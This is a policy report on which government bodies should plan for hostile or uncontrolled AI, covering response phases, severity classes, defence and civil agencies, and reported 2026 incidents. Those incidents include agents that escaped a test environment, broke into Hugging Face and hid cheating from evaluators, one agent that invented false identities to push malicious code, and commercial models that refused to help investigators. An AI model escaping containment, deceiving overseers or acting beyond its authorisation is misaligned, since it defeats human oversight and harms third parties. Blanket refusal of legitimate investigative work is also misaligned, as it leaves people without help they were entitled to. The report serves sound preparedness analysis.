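# Which government bodies should plan for hostile or uncontrolled AI systems

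## What a plan against a hostile AI has to cover

Governments keep plans for floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and reactor accidents, and for most of these threats officials know in advance which department takes charge. Planning for an advanced AI system that attacks people, or that nobody can switch off, is much newer, and it is still unsettled whose plan officials would follow and who should write it. The candidates are defence ministries, the agencies that handle civil emergencies and homeland security, the technical institutes that test AI models for governments (or a new specialist unit), and the centre of government, meaning the offices around a president or prime minister.

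In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke publicly in his annual threat update of AI systems that might one day evade human oversight and control. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate reproduced his remarks. He said that AI might never "mean" people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. He expected MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, to be thinking about what defending the country might require, but he did not say which of them should lead.

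The event is usually called loss of control. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether the term covered cases in which recovery is very hard but possible. The 2026 wording clearly includes those cases, which are the only ones in which a plan is useful.

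Other definitions are much wider. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues note that, read literally, this could cover a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, though they doubt that the drafters meant it to. Whoever writes the plan has to decide whether such incidents count, because the wide definition would produce an alarm every week, while the narrow one may never have been met.

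A hostile AI, as used here, is a system that works against human attempts to stop or correct it, whatever the cause. The term doesn't imply consciousness or malice. In emergency planning, doctrine is a set of principles, agreed in advance, for how an organisation acts against a kind of threat, such as "isolate the machines first and investigate afterwards". A contingency plan is narrower. It covers one kind of event and sets out who does what, with which means and on whose authority. For example, it could set out which official may order a data centre to disconnect, and under which law. The lead agency is the body responsible for planning and running the response, with support from other bodies.

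### The tasks

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists the steps of a response as detection, verification, containment, neutralisation of the threat, and recovery. The sequence closely follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to computer security incidents, so it resembles the work of a company's security team. An emergency planner would add consequence management, which means protecting people and restoring services during or after the event, whatever caused it.

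Detection requires both computer security skills and close knowledge of how AI models behave. Developers hold most of the information. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which the UK government commissioned from the research organisation RAND, found that detection depends on developers' tests before release and their own monitoring afterwards, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. A government body that wants early warning therefore needs its own access or a legal duty on companies to report, and the RAND study suggests that governments consider such a duty.

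Verifying an alarm means establishing that it is real, that an AI system rather than a human intruder caused it, which system it is, and whether its operators can still stop it. This is difficult because it requires forensic skill and the logs of every organisation the system has touched, some of which will not want to share them. It also requires the authority to demand records and to declare an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

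The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes that control has failed once the accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside a system's authorised scope within the time their mission allows. If the records are missing or unreliable, it recommends that operators cut the system's permissions rather than wait for proof of danger. The test is useful because people can apply it without guessing at the system's motives. But it is designed for single military operations, so a runaway logistics program would count as a failure of control long before it was serious enough to involve a minister.

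Containment means stopping the system from acting or spreading. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure on which an advanced AI system depends: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production plants and electric power, roughly in order of the harm that shutting each down would do. The engineers who run these installations have the skill to shut them down, but they may not know where the system is running or which hospitals, banks or ports share the same machines. Shutdowns further down the list require much more authority. The owner of a data centre can decide alone to disconnect it, but no company can order the shutdown of a region's network. Even governments might struggle, and Vermeer, of RAND, judged a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult.

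A contained system may still exist. Gruetzemacher argues that if the authorities lift the restrictions before it has been removed, they will face the same threat again. Removing it requires AI specialists, forensic investigators, and an inventory of every copy, account and credential the system might have used. It also requires a legal right to inspect and wipe other people's machines, and enough political support to keep services closed for longer than the public wants.

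Consequence management requires less knowledge of AI than the other parts of the plan, but more people. The response itself may cause some of the damage, because cutting power to stop an AI would also cut power to refrigerators, pumps and life-support equipment. Planners have to know the order in which services would fail, and they need emergency powers over supplies and transport. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for building this kind of resilience, although Gruetzemacher adds that the public cannot tell whether its plans would work if infrastructure failed across the whole country. He also argues that stocks of food and medicine make the threat of a shutdown more credible, because leaders will hesitate to order one unless they believe people can survive it. If he is right, departments that plan separately for containment and consequence management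 should coordinate their work.

Recovery begins when somebody with the authority to do so decides that it is safe to switch systems back on. Engineers can advise, and systems could restart in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. But Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by more than its speed. A country that restored its networks but lost its constitutional government, or its freedom to choose another course on AI, would have recovered badly, and it is for politicians to make that judgement.

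The list explains much of the disagreement about who should lead. An AI institute would know how to handle verification but not how to feed a city without electricity, and the reverse would be true of an emergency agency.

### Adversaries and accidents

How the tasks should run depends on whether the AI system is working against the people responding to it. Gruetzemacher calls loss of control adversarial when an AI system intentionally seeks to undermine human control. Accidental loss of control arises from how systems and people interact. A society may rely on AI for so long that it can no longer manage without it, or many AI systems may interact faster than anyone can supervise and drain a market or a power grid before people can intervene. The 2025 International AI Safety Report similarly distinguished between active and passive loss of control. According to the House of Lords Library's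 summary, the active kind includes systems that people have deliberately built to be hard to control. Those cases also involve a human culprit, so police and intelligence agencies would have an obvious claim to take part.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These are automatic devices, set up in advance, that cut connections when activity passes a set limit and that operators can quickly reset. Stock exchanges halt trading in a steep fall, electricity grids disconnect when the frequency strays, and reactors shut down when readings pass a safety limit. The reasoning is that nothing in an accident adapts to the response, so breaking the link between the systems ends the runaway process. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

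Because an adversary adapts, he prescribes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe measures. Someone of suitable rank must authorise each step, and each stays in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. The ladder is modelled on the nuclear strategy of the 1960s. Cold War strategists wanted every step to send the opponent a signal, but here the steps mainly keep the response in proportion and determine who has to approve it.

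This pairing affects the choice of lead agency. Gruetzemacher says governments could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, while preparing for escalation is politically difficult and requires authorisation at the national security level. A regulator of markets or power grids could run the circuit-breakers, but nobody would expect it to run the escalation ladder. A government that mostly fears accidents therefore has a reason to plan through civil regulators, while one that fears an adversary has a reason to turn to its security agencies.

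Responders would have to identify which kind of event they are facing, probably within hours and on poor evidence, and Gruetzemacher concedes that he has not worked out how they would do this. In one of his categories, AI systems deep inside several kinds of infrastructure behave like an adversary, although the behaviour arises only from complexity. A planner might partly avoid this problem by letting the automatic breakers act first in every case, since they need no diagnosis, and requiring a diagnosis only before any further action.

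Cutting across the division between adversaries and accidents, he sets three classes of severity, which he defines by the containment that an incident warrants:

- Class 0 needs no serious restriction of critical infrastructure. Responders monitor the system more closely, isolate particular machines, and at most close a single facility.
- Class 1 justifies real restrictions, such as shutting down clusters of computers or cloud regions, dividing or disconnecting networks, and recalling autonomous robots.
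- Class 2 justifies the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure on a wide scale, power included, and accepts catastrophic side effects in order to prevent something worse.

The rule is to move up a class when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the next class of measures would do. This is sensible but hard to apply, because both amounts are guesses while the event is under way. For Class 2, he wants very high confidence in the facts and the highest level of political approval, and admits that such confidence may not come quickly. He thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would itself be a disaster, although his summary table lists international shutdowns as a Class 2 breaker. Class 0 includes incidents that a developer can easily stop by itself, which hardly fit a definition that starts from extreme cost.

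### Three degrees of harm

Stix and colleagues sort events by the harm they do. They reviewed 130 works on the future of AI, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They plotted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the results to define three degrees. A deviation causes some harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

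The line between a deviation and bounded loss of control comes from American homeland security practice. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security led a Strategic National Risk Assessment, which set loss thresholds for treating a hazard as a national-level event. The threshold was $100 million in direct losses for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion.

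The threshold appeals to officials because a homeland security department has already used it for other dangers, but there is little evidence for setting it at exactly that level. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost around $30 billion, about twenty times the threshold, so any threshold below that sum would put all 12 above it. The two axes also provide less information than they seem to, because the researchers used the same cost estimate for both. Nobody knows the cost of an event on its first day, so Gruetzemacher's classes are more useful then to a duty officer, who can at least ask which measures would be needed. Apollo's threshold would be better for deciding afterwards, or in an exercise, which events deserved national attention.

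The two schemes' most severe categories do not quite match either. Apollo's strict degree centres on outcomes like extinction. Gruetzemacher has a separate category for cases in which regaining control is impossible, and notes that not all of them would end in extinction or catastrophe. He offers no response plan for these cases, only advance work to make sure they cannot arise.

### The events of 2026

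Both papers describe a hypothetical future. In the summer of 2026, governments and companies faced some real cases, which were small compared with the papers' scenarios. The most serious began inside OpenAI.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, according to its August technical report. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, and some safeguards were off so that the test would show their full ability. Starting on 8 July, agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. They ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's dataset-processing service and copied four private code repositories.

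Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's own AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion and how staff reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. By the time of publication, the company had reported the matter to law enforcement but still did not know which model was responsible. Commercial AI models had refused to help with the analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff used a freely downloadable model on their own machines. A government unit that expects to verify such an event would need to solve the problem of refusals beforehand.

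OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from the same kind of test, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that its responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after an alert on 19 July, and that the two companies saw they were probably investigating the same incident when they compared stolen credentials on 20 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people gave Reuters an earlier date, saying OpenAI realised its part on 16 July after reading Hugging Face's post. In both accounts, the report to law enforcement, which Reuters' sources identify as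 the FBI, came before OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

It is much less clear what the rest of the US government knew. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether anyone had notified the White House or the federal cybersecurity agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had communicated with law enforcement and "other government authorities", and cites an unnamed source who said the contact began when the company learned of the breach. Neither named an agency. The chapter on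 the initial response in OpenAI's technical report mentions lawyers, security consultants, outside researchers and the affected companies, but no public authority. The independent analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research does not show which agencies were told either, because OpenAI had asked the groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

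Something similar happened in Britain, where the government's AI Security Institute found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to win approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. According to Eurasia Review, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. It found no resulting harm outside the test. Because the institute is part of the government, no company had to report the incident to the state. The institute published its findings in August.

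On September 25, OpenAI said that it had notified dozens of third parties about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models during training and evaluation, and that governments and public agencies ran some of the affected websites. US newspapers named the departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI itself found the incidents in a review of past activity, and it sent notices as the review went on. It contacted the agencies as owners of affected websites. OpenAI generally withholds the names of those it notifies, so outsiders cannot tell which office learned what on which day.

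People contained all of this activity, as far as the companies and the institute have disclosed, and none of it was a loss of control in the strict sense. They had to close nothing larger than a research environment and rebuild only some clusters of servers, which is Class 0 work in Gruetzemacher's terms. Based on the damage reported so far, Apollo would call the events deviations. The events do qualify the House of Lords Library's report in January that experts agreed AI systems were not capable of undermining human control, because the agents in July got past controls their developer had built to contain them and kept going until people looked closely.

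It is hard to say whether the July agents were adversaries or an accident. OpenAI describes the intrusion as a by-product of models trying to solve a test, which sounds accidental, but it also says in the same report that models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the evaluator. OpenAI first treated the intrusion mainly as a security issue, but later in the summer it concluded, in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, that "misaligned strategies" had driven it. The label affects who is contacted. Hugging Face went to the police because it believed it had suffered a crime by an unknown attacker.

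## The case for defence ministries

The argument for defence ministries is that an AI system that hides, copies itself and changes its methods when people try to stop it behaves more like an enemy commander than a burglar or a flood. Armed forces are the part of government that prepares all year round for an intelligent opponent. Police officers, by contrast, investigate a crime after it has happened and expect to find a person behind it.

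Defence ministries have several advantages in planning for hostile or uncontrolled AI systems. They keep permanent staffs who plan for wars that may never come, and they test those plans in war games where one team plays the enemy and tries to make the plan fail. They own communications networks that do not depend on the public internet, which would matter if an AI could read or forge officials' messages. Their cyber units practise breaking into machines whose owners will not cooperate, and they can act abroad, where a regulator or police force has no authority. If an AI had copied itself onto servers in an unfriendly country, most civil agencies could do little more than ask that country's government for help.

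Gruetzemacher's escalation ladder requires authorisation at the national security level, and armed forces already have a chain of command through which they can put an urgent question to a head of government at any hour.

Most of this helps with finding and stopping an attacker. It helps less with verifying an alarm or keeping a city fed, where soldiers usually support civil authorities. Advocates would answer that a defence ministry can borrow AI specialists faster than another department can build a planning staff and a cyber force.

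### Rival states or the AI itself

People who write about defence and advanced AI often discuss two dangers together: a rival government that uses AI as a weapon, and an AI that no government directs. These would need very different plans, because a rival government has leaders who can be threatened or bargained with, and an uncontrolled AI may not.

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a talk on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a theoretical system that would outperform people at most mental work, former Pentagon official Mark Beall describes one race against China and another between humanity and its own creations. He warns that treating them as the same race invites catastrophe. The specific contingency plans he asks for concern the race with China. They cover commando raids, hypersonic missile strikes, non-physical attacks and the assassination of leading AI researchers, all of which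 a state might use against an American AI programme.

Beall says that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped human control, and no firewall could contain it. He wants work done in advance, including classified tests for loss of control, early warning of sudden jumps in capability, and shutdown mechanisms that even a superhuman system could not override. His view only partly supports the case for defence ministries. He wants the Pentagon to be ready, but if he is right, its forces would be useless once such a system was loose. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were nothing like a superintelligence, and people stopped them. There may be a wide range of systems between those agents and the one Beall fears, and a military plan would be most useful somewhere in that range.

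Jim Mitre of RAND described both dangers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He warned that a state might suddenly acquire a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber strike so complete that the victim could not strike back. He also described an AGI that escapes its confinement, acts independently on the world stage and perhaps resists being turned off. He said policymakers should think through their response to such a system, but in the newspaper's account he did not say which department should do this. Before the public hearing, senators had met privately with US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and its AI office. After that meeting, Senator Mike Rounds urged the Pentagon to work with AI companies to outpace America's adversaries, but his reported remarks did not mention an AGI acting independently.

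The clearest request for a plan against an AI itself comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a rogue AI falls into a "blind spot" in existing security doctrine, because defence planners have always prepared for human opponents. Deterrence requires an opponent that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. An uncontrolled AI might have none of the incentives that deterrence relies on, and economic sanctions or legal liability might not affect it.

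The paper proposes three preparations. Researchers should monitor for rogue AI and study it in realistic conditions on a machine with no connection to any outside network. Officials should be more careful about what they publish on catching and countering misbehaving AI. The government should also begin preparing dedicated teams and putting resources in place in case a malicious AI escapes human control. Congress would need to support all of this with legislation. But the paper is addressed to the Department of Energy's national laboratories. It proposes a new organisation inside them to change how they work with AI, and it does not say who would command the response teams.

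In *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), Ben Zweibelson considers what would follow if a superintelligent machine became a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single authority that makes the highest decisions for a whole civilisation. He complains that armed forces are building AI into their weapons and doctrine without properly debating what it might do to war, and he finds this lack of serious debate potentially more terrifying than the prospect of a machine singleton.

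His later article, Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a story that combines the two dangers. In May 2030 an American AGI asks for access to every US defence system, then takes control of them. Within 12 hours a Chinese AGI concludes that an attack is almost certain and responds, and the two systems destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. Zweibelson argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI, and he doubts that people could simply cut off a rogue system's power. He wants the military profession to advise policymakers, companies and academics on how this danger differs from nuclear weapons. The article calls for new thinking about both dangers but does not provide a plan that assigns tasks to specific units.

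Neither Beall nor Generous and colleagues propose the Pentagon as the lead agency against an uncontrolled AI. Anyone making that case has to build it from arguments these writers made for other purposes.

### From political guidance to an approved plan

The case for defence ministries rests largely on their planning procedure. The US armed forces describe theirs in their joint planning manual. It starts with the defence secretary, whom the law requires to give commanders written guidance on contingency plans, with the president's approval. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, then turns the guidance into assignments for the combatant commands, which direct US forces in a region or in a field such as cyberspace.

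The command's staff first analyses the mission, writing down what it knows, what it is assuming, what the force may not do, and what outcome the politicians want. It works out what the opponent is most likely to do and the most dangerous thing it could do. Then it drafts several courses of action, tests each one against officers playing the opponent, and compares the results. The commander chooses one, and the staff turns it into a plan with annexes on matters such as intelligence, supply and communications.

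The defence secretary and senior civilians review the work periodically and can change its aims or ask for other options. Other commands and the armed services check whether they could supply what the plan requires, and reviewers assess whether it would achieve its aim at an acceptable cost. Even after the secretary approves a plan, carrying it out takes a separate order. A concept plan, or CONPLAN, is an outline that needs more work before forces can use it, while a full operation plan is detailed enough to include schedules for moving troops and equipment.

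The early steps of planning for a hostile AI would be useful even if the later ones failed. Planners would have to write down their assumptions, such as that the telephones still work or that a cloud company's engineers will cooperate, and someone else would have to ask what happens if those assumptions are wrong.

The war game is a greater difficulty, because nobody knows an AI at large as well as officers know a foreign army after years of intelligence about how it fights. The isolated machine that Generous and colleagues propose might supply some of that knowledge, as might the logs of the July intrusion. In 2023 Zweibelson accused military organisations of simplifying complex problems until their usual procedures fit them, and his criticism also applies here. If planners gave the AI a headquarters and a supply line because their template had a space for each, they could prepare for an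 opponent unlike the real one.

### The plan against zombies

US planners have practised on zombies, a much less plausible enemy than hostile AI. In 2011, trainees at US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, wrote CONPLAN 8888, "Counter-Zombie Dominance", which the magazine *Foreign Policy* brought to public attention in 2014. The document states that it was not designed as a joke, and the command explained that it was a training tool and not a real plan. Instructors had found that zombie scenarios worked well for teaching the planning procedure. Using zombies also avoided the trouble that would follow if the public mistook an exercise against a real country for American policy.

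The trainees filled in the standard format seriously. They sorted zombies by origin, such as disease, radiation and evil magic, and included vegetarian zombies, which threaten only plants. They divided the campaign into phases, ending with the restoration of civil authority. They also noted that the law regulates military operations only where they affect human and animal life, so it would place almost no restrictions on attacking zombies.

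People planning for hostile or uncontrolled AI could learn from this. A few officers can draft a plan without evidence that the enemy exists, and the draft will show which tasks nobody has assigned and whether anyone has decided when the soldiers hand back control. Sorting the enemy by origin also makes sense for AI, since an accident and an adversary call for different measures. The legal point only partly applies, because although the laws of war do not protect an AI system either, somebody owns every machine it runs on, and other people may depend on those machines.

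The exercise cannot show whether such a plan would work. The enemy came from popular fiction, so no fact could prove the trainees wrong. Zombies are also easier to plan against than a hostile AI system, which could read the plan, imitate the commander's voice or hide until the search ended. The trainees' work also never went through the stages at which other commands say whether they have the forces and a defence secretary accepts the risk. A real plan would meet resistance at those stages, particularly if it proposed shutting down a commercial data centre.

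### What defence ministries have done

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to think about AGI, though mainly as something that the Pentagon or its rivals would use. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the committee. Other members include the second-in-command of each armed service and of the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the department's chief AI officer. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress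 by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report open to the public. Its mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

Its first duty is to develop a policy for evaluating and adopting systems more advanced than any that exist, and for limiting their risks. Members must forecast how the technology will develop, study how it would affect military networks, and write a strategy that covers people's ability to override it. They must also develop "counter-artificial intelligence strategies", which the text ties to the use of AI by adversaries of the United States rather than to AI systems that are themselves hostile.

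The mandate therefore covers the systems of the Pentagon and its rivals, but not the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The membership is also odd for a body that might write a contingency plan. It omits the under secretary for policy, who by law helps the secretary prepare the guidance for such plans, and the head of Cyber Command, although the secretary may add people.

In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public evidence as of 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met, but they add that the law does not require the department to announce either. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and its busy members might delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing within 60 days on the department's plans, and the areas he suggested concerned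 competition with China.

The defence act for fiscal 2027 could go further, but as of 17 November 2026 Congress still had to negotiate and pass it, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and the Senate committee's would require a review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports. The Senate committee stressed human judgement and responsibility while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These provisions would govern the department's own AI, but planners could at least learn from the incident reports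 what early trouble looks like.

One House proposal does mention loss of control. Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have the defence secretary review the danger from systems in the department that resist shutdown or evade oversight and that nobody can reliably contain. The department could not spend money on a system that the secretary judged an unacceptable risk to human control. A further ban would cover any advanced system that shows it can materially deceive the people responsible for controlling it, whether or not the deception works. A strict reading of this ban might exclude models from the Pentagon's own suppliers, given the concealment OpenAI has reported.

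A Senate bill from October 2026, proposed by Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would give the Pentagon information that planners need. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to disclose past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would also have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery, and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding it material. These requirements would partly fill the gap that Somani and colleagues found in government detection, but they would cover only the Pentagon's large contractors.

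Japan's Defence Ministry issued a new Defence AI Vision on 27 November 2026. It declares that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", which is stronger than the earlier requirement to ensure human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*. The vision's five principles include keeping human judgement in decisions and not accepting AI recommendations blindly. The ministry expects to use AI for radar and satellite analysis, cyber defence and supply, and wants to avoid depending too much on one vendor. All of this concerns the ministry's own use of AI. A commander who follows the principles will be less likely to lose control of a military system, but the principles don't cover how to deal with somebody else's system.

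None of these measures is a contingency plan against an AI acting on its own. Armed forces normally classify their contingency plans, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a plan exists.

### Objections and replies

Planners who think of an AI as an enemy may favour force because armed forces are equipped to use it. Force could fail against software and still do great damage. Generous and colleagues include physical force among the tools that may lose their effect once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power. Beall, who wants a stronger military, calls talk of bombing data centres irresponsible.

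Defenders of military planning can reply that part of its purpose is to expose bad options before a crisis. A staff that has compared several courses of action can tell a minister that destroying one data centre would leave copies running elsewhere. But the staff also chooses which options to compare, and officers are likely to know more about air strikes than about revoking an AI agent's passwords. The reply is stronger if AI engineers and power companies help to choose the options. Legal limits on using troops at home would rule out some options whoever chooses them.

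Preparations that the United States considers defensive may look threatening to China. A unit that could find and disable a rogue AI on foreign servers could also disable a rival's AI that was working normally, and the rival cannot tell which purpose the unit is for. Beall warns that governments may be more tempted to start a pre-emptive war as they come to believe that AGI would bring a permanent advantage. Generous and colleagues add that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines on AI, or how far an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict.

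As a remedy, Beall wants a treaty with China, and the Los Alamos paper recommends agreed rules on attacking AI infrastructure and measures to build confidence between governments. A state could also outline its plan to rivals, since they too would have reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. Putting a civil agency in charge of the plan would reduce rivals' alarm, but only slightly if the agency had to call on the same military cyber units.

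Secrecy is harder to defend, but a defence ministry can argue that an AI, unlike a flood or a pandemic, can read a plan and prepare for it. Developers train AI models on public text, including discussions of how to catch a misbehaving model. Generous and colleagues compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans.

Yet cloud companies, hospitals and power firms would have to do much of the work, and they cannot rehearse a plan they are not allowed to see. A government could publish the part that says who decides and under which law, and classify the technical methods. Congress has already required something similar of the steering committee, whose report must have a public text but may have a secret annex. Moving the task out of the defence ministry would not necessarily open it to scrutiny. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that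 the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

The Pentagon's own use of AI presents a more serious problem. In September 2026, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that up to two million people a week use its GenAI.mil platform, and that perhaps 80,000 used AI before the platform existed (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). He rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". Vincent reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, agreed in May to put their AI on the department's classified networks. The department asked for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, up from $225 million the year before (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

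A department in this position has reasons to ignore a warning. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to the War Department (the administration's current name for the Defense Department), he said in a speech that month that the department would treat barriers to AI, including those in testing and evaluation, as operational risks. An official who wanted to disconnect a popular system because it had begun to resist its operators would be creating such a barrier.

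The best argument for defence ministries is that they know the systems they use. Outsiders cannot easily inspect classified networks, and a ministry that is a large customer can demand information that a company might refuse to give a regulator, as Banks and Gillibrand propose. Even Senator Richard Blumenthal, a critic of the Pentagon, thinks it could assess these risks very effectively but has so far avoided the responsibility, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava.

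Defence ministries' knowledge does not remove their conflict of interest, and the proposals in Congress do little to address it. Foushee's amendment would leave the defence secretary to decide which of his own department's systems were too dangerous to keep. A government could use military planners but give an outside body the power to declare a Pentagon system out of control. That body's staff would have security clearances and would not answer to the secretary.

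## The case for civil emergency and homeland security agencies

Emergency planners write "all-hazards" plans, which deal with the loss of power, water or communications and leave other people to deal with the cause. A hospital that loses its computers has to treat the same patients whether a storm, a criminal gang or an AI system caused the failure. These plans have an advantage against a hostile AI because generators and paper records help in both an attack and an accident, so relief could begin before anyone had settled which it was.

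Private companies run much of the American power grid, payment system and data networks, and many hospitals. They deal with civil agencies far more often than with the military. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps these companies protect their systems. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), in the same department, plans disaster relief with states and towns. Somani and colleagues warn that critical failures in advanced AI could disrupt many essential services and make existing weaknesses worse. Officials would then need to know which pumping station to repair first and whom to call there, and a civil agency is more likely than the military to have that information.

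They may need that list often. A 2026 RAND paper describes AI misbehaviour, from minor mistakes to physical damage, as a new "baseline feature" of the risks that businesses and countries face. If so, an agency that handles emergencies every week would get more practice than one that trains for war.

### Civil defence

In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, describes what such an agency might prepare. He wants volunteers trained in first aid and search and rescue, local stocks of medicine, fuel, food and water, and hospitals that can handle mass casualties while their computers are impaired. The government would also encourage households to install batteries and generators, and would explain the likely dangers in pamphlets. Franco thinks Sweden and Taiwan have gone further than the United States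 in preparing this way.

He wants each town prepared to look after itself because an attack through computer networks could cause crises in many regions at the same time. After a hurricane or an earthquake, the United States sends crews and supplies from regions that escaped the damage, but after such an attack there might be nobody to send.

Franco also wants companies to keep procedures that work without the internet. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline disrupted the company's accounting and billing and the flow of fuel to the East Coast. He suspects the company had not prepared properly to shut down and restart the pipeline by hand. He recommends PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), a military practice of keeping three substitutes ready for any essential system. A water company might use the internet first, then a private line, then radio, and finally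 send somebody in a van.

Franco worries mainly about people who use AI to attack, and mentions AI itself seizing control of drones only as a future possibility. His proposals would apply almost as well to a hostile AI, because fuel and medicine are useful whoever the attacker is. But these civil defence measures would only give others time to find and stop the attacker, and a hostile AI that remained active could keep causing new damage until the stocks ran out.

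### China's emergency system

China has put AI on the same list as earthquakes and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how officials are fitting AI into an emergency system from the early 2000s called "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" refers to the emergency plans kept by each level of government, and the "systems" are the institutions, procedures and laws behind them. Together they are meant to settle who is responsible before a disaster and let officials mobilise resources quickly once it starts.

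The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

- Prevention and preparedness
- Monitoring and early warning
- Response and rescue
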